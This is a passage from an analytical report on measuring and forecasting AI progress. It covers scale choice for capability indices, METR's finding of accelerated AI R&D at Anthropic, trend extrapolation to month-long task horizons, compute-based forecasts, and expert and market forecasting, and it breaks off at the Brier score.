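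Some comparisons hold under all of these choices. GPT-5 leads GPT-4 in their ability profiles, for example, and it also leads under every one of Fourati's rules that ranks one above the other. But the gaps between systems can change even when their order doesn't. In Zhu's price index, the choice of benchmarks barely affected the models' ranking but changed the estimated fall in prices. Measuring the speed of progress therefore requires checking the gaps as well as the order.

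## Whether progress has sped up

A measure can show that one model is better than another if it ranks them correctly. Showing how fast AI is improving also requires measuring the size of the gap between them. Showing acceleration is harder still, because it requires comparing gaps in different parts of the scale. If a point at the top of the scale represents less improvement than a point at the bottom, steady progress can look like acceleration.

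Suppose one new model comes out each year, and three scales all rank the four models correctly:

| Scale | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Steady |
| B (A squared) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | Speeding up |
| C (square root of A) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 | Slowing down |

Choosing between these scales requires some reason to think that equal distances on one of them represent equal gains, and knowing which model is better doesn't provide that reason.

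### Why there may be no right scale

According to a sceptical argument from 2026, there is no good y-axis for plotting AI capability. The ECI rises in nearly a straight line, which suggests steady improvement, while time horizons curve steeply upwards, which suggests explosive improvement. The argument is that the two charts show almost the same thing on different axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

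The distances between ECI scores depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes between ability and test score. On a test with a slope of 1, that curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. Another curve would give different values, and the data are little help in choosing between them. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the line fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.87 compared with 0.86 for the S-curve.

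The method also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. If models were improving more slowly each year but the newest tests responded more sharply to small gains, scores could keep rising as fast as before. The ECI's equation can separate these two effects only because it assumes a shared shape. Without that assumption, the scores would support little more than a ranking.

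Time horizons have a true zero, but they have a similar problem. On METR's tasks, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, so it grows roughly exponentially with the raw score. If four successive models solved 40%, 46%, 52% and 58% of the tasks, their horizons might be 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Progress would look steady on a chart of the scores but accelerating on a chart of the horizons.

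Treating hours as units of capability leads to strange conclusions. METR's revised 50% time horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon, so by this measure, one version upgrade was a greater advance than all earlier AI progress combined. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and at 80% success the upgrade added only about 40% as much as all earlier progress. But better data would not fix the problem, because any doubling of the horizon adds as many minutes as all earlier progress.

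One reply is that employers pay for labor by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may be twice as valuable. This is plausible for some work, although finishing an 8-hour task is not the same as doing a day's work. Another reply is that most measures of AI rise together, so they must be tracking something real. That is better evidence for how the models rank than for how far apart they are. Two early thermometers could both show that one day was hotter than another but give different sizes for the gap. Physicists eventually built a proper temperature scale, so AI researchers may yet find a better scale for AI progress.

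People can also avoid much of the problem by making narrower claims. "Horizons on METR's tasks used to double every seven months and now double every four" is a claim about software tasks and how long they take people. It can be true even if nobody knows how to measure capability in general, and it is precise enough that later results could contradict it.

Sudden changes are also more informative than gradual ones. If a line's slope doubles at some date, it also doubles there on any other smooth scale, because changing the scale stretches the line equally just before and just after that date. Squaring the values on scale A turns a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sharp corner. A sharp corner means either that progress changed or that the measure has a join at that point. But with only a dozen noisy scores, it can be hard to tell a corner from a curve.

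### The change of slope in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewarded for success. The match is only rough because the first reasoning models came out in September, the month in which Epoch AI starts its trend line of 14 points a year.

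To check whether the acceleration was real, Epoch AI looked for it in four measures. Progress sped up on three of them, but not on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools. That test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

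METR's first study had also suggested that horizons might have begun doubling every three to five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported this. It accepts the later, firmer evidence of a faster pace but expects that pace to be temporary. Developers can multiply their spending on reinforcement learning without greatly increasing their total computing budgets, but only while it takes up a small share of those budgets.

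Another possible explanation is that the tests changed. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best, so adding them to the index may have favoured those models. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones on average, so a given gain in ability raises their scores more.

METR's suite also combines short and long tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter take people a few seconds, and most of the rest come from HCAST, whose tasks are much longer. Raw scores began rising faster at about 25%, just where the short tasks run out. The longer tasks could explain the faster rise because they involve more steps, so a small gain in reliability per step has a much larger effect on them.

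A strange result supports this explanation. Counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes would lower its 50% horizon by about 25%. METR fits one curve to short and long tasks together, and failures on short tasks flatten it. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

These findings show only that the change of slope could be partly an artifact. The newer benchmarks would also have steeper slopes if progress had really accelerated and the ECI had measured it correctly. Older tests may have flatter slopes just because most of the models in the data are far above their difficulty. The evidence for faster progress is fairly good for programming and mathematics but much weaker for AI in general.

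Three kinds of data would help to separate the accounts:

- Epoch AI could recalculate the index using only benchmarks that existed before 2024 and still had room for improvement, then do the same for tests that need little reasoning. If the corner appears in both, new tests did not create it.
- METR could look for the corner using its long tasks alone. It would need more tasks of 30 seconds to 5 minutes, since the early models failed nearly everything longer.
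- Evaluators could run the same models with reasoning switched on and off. If reasoning raises ability as much on old tests as on new ones, the gain is general.

Ho and colleagues claim that their method can detect rapid acceleration, such as the kind AI might cause by automating AI research. The method estimates models' abilities without using release dates, so an analyst can plot the estimates against those dates and look for a change in slope.

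Larger changes become visible sooner. In the data, the best models gained 0.55 units a year. If that rate had suddenly doubled, the best model after three months would have been only about 0.14 units above the old trend line, less than the gap of about 0.2 units between the first and tenth best models. After a year it would have been 0.55 units above, which would be easy to see. But the test can't detect a join in the scale, because a join would change the estimated abilities.

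### What METR found at Anthropic

The public ECI shows no second change in slope before November 2026. The best score stayed close to the earlier trend until Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points above it, and one model can't establish a new trend. Time horizons for public models don't settle whether progress has sped up either, because METR changed both its tasks and its calculation between its January estimate and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

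METR got a different result inside Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees, and it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The data included test scores for three unreleased models that, according to The Indian Express, had finished training between July and October. METR found that the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the previous two.

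Estimates of the acceleration differ according to the models and methods used. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the figures from Anthropic's system cards, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarizes METR's alternative calculations:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz |
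| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Mowshowitz |
| AECI, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| Calculation that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice (1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it) | METR |

METR's overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and it covers only well-specified tasks. The interval around 1.9 mostly reflects noise in one calculation, so the wider range in the last row better represents the overall uncertainty. Even that range doesn't show whether AECI points are worth the same at low and high scores. The claim of "two years of progress in one" is correct only if they are, because it compares Anthropic's rise through lower scores with its later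 rise through higher ones.

The unreleased models matter because a single jump can look like acceleration. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it put the earlier trend at 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above that trend, and Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above, or about five months ahead. If progress jumped by 5.8 points once and then continued at the old rate, it would look 1.9 times as fast as before when measured over six months, but only 1.2 times as fast over two years.

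Mowshowitz accepts that the public models could fit a single jump at Mythos with little change otherwise. He argues that the newer internal models rule this out because they continue along a steeper line. This is fairly good evidence against a single jump, but it comes from only a few models, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that METR does not think they explain why it lasted. METR also believes other causes played a large part in late 2025.

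The 80% applies to the increase in Anthropic's pace, not to all of its progress. If the company used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, additional help from AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and without it Anthropic would make 1.2 units a year. The current pace would be twice the old one, but only about 1.7 times what it would be without the additional help. This calculation leaves out the help that AI already gave before October 2025.

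Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

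KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report in a May review, arguing that the company had relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

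Staff surveys are still among the least useful evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already doubted a much smaller figure, judging it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

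AI could make individual employees much faster while speeding up the company much less. Suppose half of a research project is work by people and half is waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the experiments, the project takes 54% as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. "12 times" and "about twice" could therefore both be true, although this doesn't show that the employees' estimates were right.

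Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and cannot yet contribute very significantly to model training on its own. This limits how much AI could be driving its own improvement, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times.

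### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Much of the case for the 80% figure is therefore missing from the public version. Anthropic also refused a few of METR's requests for data. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other companies go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the following weeks. That analysis could add useful detail, but it would not be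 an independent check.

There is some reason to trust METR's judgement. It does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking for evidence to support a view it already held. But there were several ways to interpret the evidence, and METR's staff disagreed about them.

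uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, includes its list of possible errors in both directions. METR may have overstated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the AECI's focus on tasks that are easy to check, or to reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may have understated it if some growth rates are still rising, if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further, or if the AECI misses some of the models' growing effects in the real world.

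The focus on checkable tasks is a serious limitation. At OpenAI, the calculated 80% horizon on real research tasks barely grew between March and October. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which concerns a different company, but it shows that agents can improve rapidly on clearly defined tasks without becoming much more reliable at everyday research.

### Was Anthropic catching up?

Anthropic's later growth would look fast if its earlier growth had been unusually slow. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation of this kind in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. On the public ECI, OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not roughly double until late 2025. The two companies may therefore have had the same speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it later.

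This explanation is attractive because it doesn't need a new cause for an event that looks much like OpenAI's speedup in 2024, which nobody credited to coding agents, since agents were much weaker then. It also fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models, because that should dilute a change specific to Anthropic.

OpenAI's results in 2026 are also evidence against METR's explanation. Its researchers use AI agents heavily too, but the scores of its best public models rose by only about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If agents had doubled the pace at both companies, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time. This evidence is only moderate, since OpenAI may have had much better unreleased models or used its agents less effectively.

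The catch-up account is also incomplete, because it explains why Anthropic's line became steeper without showing that reinforcement learning was the cause. METR, which saw internal data on training and algorithms that nostalgebraist did not, judged that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration. Both explanations could be partly right. A late start on reinforcement learning could account for much of the change in 2025, and help from AI could have kept progress fast in 2026.

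### How the public and internal results can both be right

The public frontier follows whichever company is ahead, so a company that is behind can double its pace without changing the frontier at all. Suppose company O leads with a score of 150 in October 2025 and gains 14 points a year. Company A is at 143 and has just doubled its pace from 10 points a year to 20:

| | October 2025 | October 2026 | October 2027 |
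|---|---|---|---|
| Company O | 150 | 164 | 178 |
| Company A | 143 | 163 | 183 |
| Best score | 150 | 164 | 183 |

In the first year the best score rises by 14 points, as usual, even though A is improving twice as fast as before. In the second year A takes the lead and the best score rises by 19. If A kept each model private for six months, its best public score in October 2027 would be only 173, and the public frontier would still rise by 14 points a year. Someone with access to A's unreleased models would see the acceleration long before the public did.

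Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 could be an early sign that Anthropic's faster pace is reaching the public frontier. It is 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5's score from five months earlier, a rate of about 28 points a year. But each score is uncertain by several points, and the two come from different editions of the index, so results from another model or two could change this interpretation.

Revenue growth has also sped up, partly because the leading companies grow at different rates. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total revenue grows faster even if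 neither company's growth rate increases.

Analysts can measure how many months Anthropic took to match a given score after OpenAI reached it. If that delay shrinks, Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI, even if a point represents more progress in some parts of the scale than in others. But analysts can't use the delay to tell whether AI as a whole is speeding up, because it would also shrink if OpenAI slowed down.

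Later models should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic simply got its gains from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, its trend line should continue at roughly the new slope. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper, and other companies that rely heavily on AI agents should eventually show the same pattern.

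## Forecasting by extending measured trends

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to fit a line to past results and extend it. This assumes that the causes of progress will keep working about as well as before, but it doesn't require a theory of why AI improves.

This method has a respectable record. METR found in early 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years, and they have grown faster since. The best public ECI score stayed close to a straight line from late 2024 to September 2026, even as the lead passed between OpenAI and Anthropic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a revised version of METR's first study, found that without the shortest tasks, horizons grew about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025 than the full series had since 2019.

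Trends like these can continue when any one research idea fails, because researchers move on to another. They are more vulnerable to a change that affects all the research at once, such as a shortage of computing power.

### The choices behind a date

Suppose the best system at the end of 2026 has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. Someone wants to know when AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. If the doubling time stays constant:

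waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

The target is 50 times the current horizon, which is 5.6 doublings. That takes about 20 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 40 months at the older doubling time of 7 months. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, estimate a doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, which gives 24 months. The forecast therefore ranges from autumn 2028 to spring 2030, depending on the start date chosen for the trend.

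Measuring a trend from a very recent start date can be badly misleading. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it estimated that its internal index had risen by 28.8 points a year since Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 15.5 before. Starting one model later, at Opus 4.6, gave 67.4 points a year, but that estimate covered only two months. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement and was close to the old trend.

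Other choices change the number of doublings needed:

| Change to the example | Change in doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require 80% success, if that horizon is a fifth as long | +2.3 | +8 months | +16 months |
| Use the times of people who know the project, if they are 5 to 18 times as fast | +2.3 to +4.2 | +8 to +15 months | +16 to +29 months |
| Allow for a constant 33-fold gap between tests and real work | +5.0 | +18 months | +35 months |
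| Aim for a working month (167 hours) instead of a year | −3.6 | −13 months | −25 months |

The first two rows use ratios from Kwa and colleagues, and the 33-fold gap is Naam's estimate for OpenAI. Part of that gap may come from whose times are used, so adding the second and third rows could count the same delay twice.

The 18-month delay also depends on the horizon on real work growing as fast as the horizon on tests. Suppose the test horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but the real-work horizon starts at 1.2 hours and doubles only every 7 months. After 20 months, the test horizon would be 2,000 hours and the real-work horizon about 9 hours. The gap would have grown from 33-fold to about 220-fold, and the real-work horizon would take more than six years from the start to reach 2,000 hours.

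The essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* compares AI with manufacturing to explain why rates of improvement could differ between kinds of work. Many products get cheaper as production grows, but wind turbines have done so more slowly than solar panels or transistors. Likewise, AI could improve steadily at every kind of work, but much more slowly at some than at others.

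A forecast also depends on its starting point. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, forecasts starting from the two ends of that interval would be 13 months apart, even with the same assumptions about future growth.

The forecast also depends on whether the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the 20 months in the example fall to 16. If each takes 10% more time, they rise to 26. The difference is modest over five or six doublings but grows without limit after that. If doublings kept shortening by 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. AI Futures, a forecasting group, uses a model in which doublings can speed up.

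Hours may also stop being a steady measure of difficulty. Fithian notes that METR's tasks take at most about 30 hours, and that the relationship between time and difficulty may not hold for longer ones. If 500-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 50-hour tasks, a small gain in ability could multiply the horizon by ten. If difficulty instead rises unusually steeply over that range, the horizon could stall even as AI keeps improving.

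Finally, the forecaster has to decide what level of the index counts as reaching a milestone. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings at Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, possibly less than a year away. But the trend line doesn't show what level corresponds to full recursive self-improvement, so two people could accept the same line and disagree by years because they chose different levels.

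### How the method does on past data

Researchers can back-test a forecasting method by applying it only to results available at an earlier date and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

Early studies tried to predict scores from training compute. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, David Owen found in 2024 that compute could predict average performance across a large set of tasks but not performance on individual tasks. This pattern is common in forecasting because individual surprises partly cancel out in an average. A good forecast of general progress may therefore not help someone who cares about one ability.

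In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues used about 100 public models to avoid the expense of training new ones. They assumed that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a few underlying abilities. They could then use smaller models to predict some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones, and simpler tests to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent.

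An ability can seem to appear suddenly when a task needs many correct steps in a row, because steady gains in accuracy on each step produce a sharp rise in the share of tasks completed. A forecaster who tracks accuracy on each step gets an earlier warning.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods using 38 models and six benchmarks. Some methods predicted scores directly from the release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the scores. One general measure was the main pattern in the benchmark results, and the other was a rating from users' votes between pairs of answers. The typical errors for the best models, in percentage points, were:

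| Starting information | Direct prediction | Through the main pattern | Through users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |

The smallest errors came from using only the date to predict a general measure, then forecasting from that measure. This supports using a general score, but some of the test periods lasted only about two months, so the results are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts several years ahead.

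Pimpale and colleagues used models' release dates and user ratings to forecast results on tests for agents. They predicted that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. The best score at about that time was 80.9%, six points lower. But their curve assumed a perfect score was possible, whereas OpenAI's audit suggests a ceiling near 84%. A score of 80.9% is about 96% of that ceiling, so progress may have been faster than they forecast even though the score was lower.

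The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, was that agents would match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. This forecast is harder to fault, because the interval reflects the uncertainty and almost any plausible result would fall inside it. An interval that wide is not very useful for planning, though.

Ho and colleagues back-tested their method by extending the trend in their general score from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived. They chose this date because it was about the worst for their method. The extended trend underestimated the next year's progress only slightly. Missing a major change in how developers train models therefore caused only a small error over one year, though the error would have kept growing.

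Knowing when to abandon an old trend line is also hard. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, their method still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A forecaster who switches to a steeper line after every detected acceleration will often be extrapolating from noise.

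### The projection for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues projected when AI would reach a 50% horizon of 167 hours, the number of hours a person works in a month. They chose this length partly because new employees often take about that long to learn enough about a company to be useful. Their central estimate was mid-2029. The paper gives the range as mid-2028 to mid-2030 in one place and mid-2028 to mid-2031 in another. If horizons kept growing as they had in 2024 and 2025, AI would probably reach 167 hours in 2027, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that trend because it came from only seven models.

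Results since then favor the faster trend. The table continues two of their trends from OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes when it came out in April 2025:

| Model | At 207 days per doubling | At 143 days per doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.9 hours | 7.7 hours | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 6 hours | 10 hours | At least 16 hours |

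METR's estimates exceed both lines, though the interval for Opus 4.6 includes the faster line and nearly reaches the slower one. METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a seven-month doubling time was too slow, but weak evidence of by how much.

Nobody has reliably measured a horizon of 167 hours. If the best horizon at the end of 2026 is 40 hours, AI will reach 167 hours around August 2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or in early 2028 with a doubling time of 7 months. If the best horizon is only 16 hours, those dates move to about the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. All four dates are earlier than the original central estimate of mid-2029.

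A different benchmark could have produced a much worse forecast. When Kwa and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified instead of their own tasks, the doubling time was about 70 days, half as long as on their tasks over a similar period. Starting from o3's time horizon, growth at that rate would have reached month-long tasks by July 2026. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's estimates of human time were too low for the easiest tasks, which made weaker models' horizons too short and growth look too fast.

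Reaching 167 hours would not show that AI can do any job a person can do in a month. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that METR's original longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Kinniment and colleagues have since added more open-ended work, but the old projection was about the cleaner tasks.

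### The projection for October 2028

Ho and colleagues projected their general score to October 2028, assuming it rises by 0.55 units a year, and got about 4.4. They converted this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Either the projected score or the conversion could be wrong even if the other is right, so each needs its own check.

Recent scores are on or ahead of the projected schedule. One of these units equals about 24 ECI points, so the projection passes through roughly 164 in September 2026 and 167 in November, and reaches 192 in October 2028. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. At 14 points a year, the frontier would reach 192 in about August 2028 starting from Astra's score, or March 2028 starting from Fable 5.2's. These conversions are approximate because Epoch AI has since changed the index's benchmarks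 and statistical method.

The translation into hours gives about 6.7 hours for GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out after Ho and colleagues had fitted the translation. That is encouragingly close to METR's estimate of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. However, these are different versions of the model, and 6 hours is well within the range of METR's tasks. No similar comparison supports the translation at several hundred hours.

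The projected "17 weeks" is 680 hours if a week means 40 working hours, but 2,856 if it means all 168 hours. The paper's formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is between the two and close to a working year. The score is therefore a better basis than the number of weeks for comparing the projection with METR's results.

The start date has a large effect here too. Ho and colleagues found growth of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after. Extending the trend for three years at 0.69 instead of 0.55 adds about 0.4 units to the score but makes the projected horizon 4.7 times as long.

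### Forecasting from computing, data and algorithms

Instead of extending scores, a forecaster can estimate what goes into AI systems and how much each input helps. Ho and colleagues' equation for this is:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much ability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units a year, which leaves 0.25 for compute. With their estimate of 0.168 for k, that implies that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Combined with their translation into time horizons, this shows what slower growth in compute might do:

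| Growth in training compute | Gain in ability per year | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year | 0.55 units | 4.1 months |
| 2-fold a year | 0.41 units | 5.4 months |
| None | 0.30 units | 7.5 months |

The last row is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms alone range from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so with no growth in compute, the horizon could take anywhere from 4.5 months to almost two years to double. The table also treats algorithms as independent of compute, but researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a shortage of compute could slow algorithmic progress too.

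Growth of 4.5-fold a year is hard to sustain because it multiplies compute by about 91 over three years. If a dollar buys twice as much computing by then, a $1 billion training run would become a $46 billion one. Developers also have to wait for data centers, chips and power, and Ho and colleagues cite an argument that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute. A line fitted to past scores would not reflect these limits until scores began to rise more slowly.

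Data could limit some abilities more than others. People have written a limited amount of text, but developers can generate practice problems in mathematics and programming and have a program check the answers. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training is harder when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If each choice takes three months to test, an AI system can make many choices at once but still has to wait three months to learn from any of them.

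If AI systems take over more of AI research, as METR thinks is happening at Anthropic, algorithms could improve faster than before and make up for slower growth in compute. Forecasting this requires estimating how much the automation helps, which is at least as difficult as extending a trend.

Forecasts based on inputs such as training compute have so far been no more accurate than those based on release date. In back-tests by Pimpale and colleagues, training compute did worse than release date in both methods that used a general measure of ability. Release date works well because compute and algorithms have improved together, so it reflects both. Developers also no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. But inputs can show why a trend might speed up or slow down, which matters most when compute and algorithms stop growing together.

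### When the measure bends but progress continues

One measure of AI progress can level off while AI keeps improving. Airliners stopped getting faster decades ago, but passengers mostly wanted cheaper travel, and airlines found other ways to provide it. Similarly, chip makers wanted denser chips as a way to make better computers, so they could keep making computers more efficient when density grew more slowly. By this argument, AI developers want useful systems, so when one way of improving them reaches its limit, developers will find another, and some other measure will keep rising.

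The history of AI progress gives this argument considerable support. Models kept improving on harder tests after MMLU saturated, and time horizons grew rapidly while perplexity barely changed. Someone forecasting AI progress from either MMLU or perplexity would have expected a slowdown that did not happen.

However, the argument is much more useful for explaining why a flat line need not mean the end of progress than for predicting when AI will reach a particular level. Anyone who can switch measures afterwards can nearly always find one that is still rising, but it may be the wrong one for the purpose. The calculated 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks barely grew between March and October 2026, and a company that needs reliable help with such tasks gains little from a faster rise on another measure.

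Forecasters can guard against this by choosing the measure in advance and saying which results would count against them. Malo and colleagues do this for their claim that AI agents could lead companies to build software instead of buying it. They would treat a longer doubling time as evidence against the claim that agents are improving, and unchanged software spending and installations as evidence against the claim that customers are switching. The first forecast could be right and the second wrong without anyone redefining progress.

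## Forecasting by expert judgement

People can account for a coming electricity shortage, a new law or a better training method before it affects any scores. They can also weigh indicators that disagree, such as METR's time horizons and OpenAI's records of real research tasks. No formula determines how much weight to give each when forecasting when AI could do most office work. Supporters of expert judgement think that informed people can still make a reasonable estimate, and that combining many estimates cancels out some of the errors.

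People can also say in advance how a result would change their minds. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute that surveyed 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, generalists who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the medians as 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% if they assumed that AI was beating human researchers at month-long projects. One or two people could shift the median of such a small group, but both groups gave their estimates before the evidence arrived.

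### From many guesses to one forecast

Researchers usually survey a large group once, but with a panel they question the same people repeatedly, so they can tell a change of mind from a change of respondents. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it until the question closes, and the site publishes a combined forecast. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents, the traders together put the chance at roughly 30%.

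Market prices are harder to interpret for distant events. If savings earn 4% a year, $1 in 2050 is worth about 39 cents today, so even someone certain of the event should pay no more than 39 cents for a contract that pays $1 then. A price of 20 cents would imply a probability of about 51%.

Surveys and panels often report the median, which limits the effect of extreme answers. If five people expect an event in 2030, 2032, 2040, 2060 and 2100, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2052.

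Combining answers works best when people make different mistakes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to a survey question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The researchers warn that the answers are not independent, because the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts. The 241 answers may therefore add little to those polls. Experts who read the same papers and charts also give answers that are not fully independent, though the problem is milder.

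### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration alone does not make their forecasts useful. Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. Ann gives every event a 30% chance, so she is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Ben gives 90% to 20 of the events, of which 18 happen, and 15% to the other 80, of which 12 happen. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are far more informative.

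The Brier score measures both qualities:

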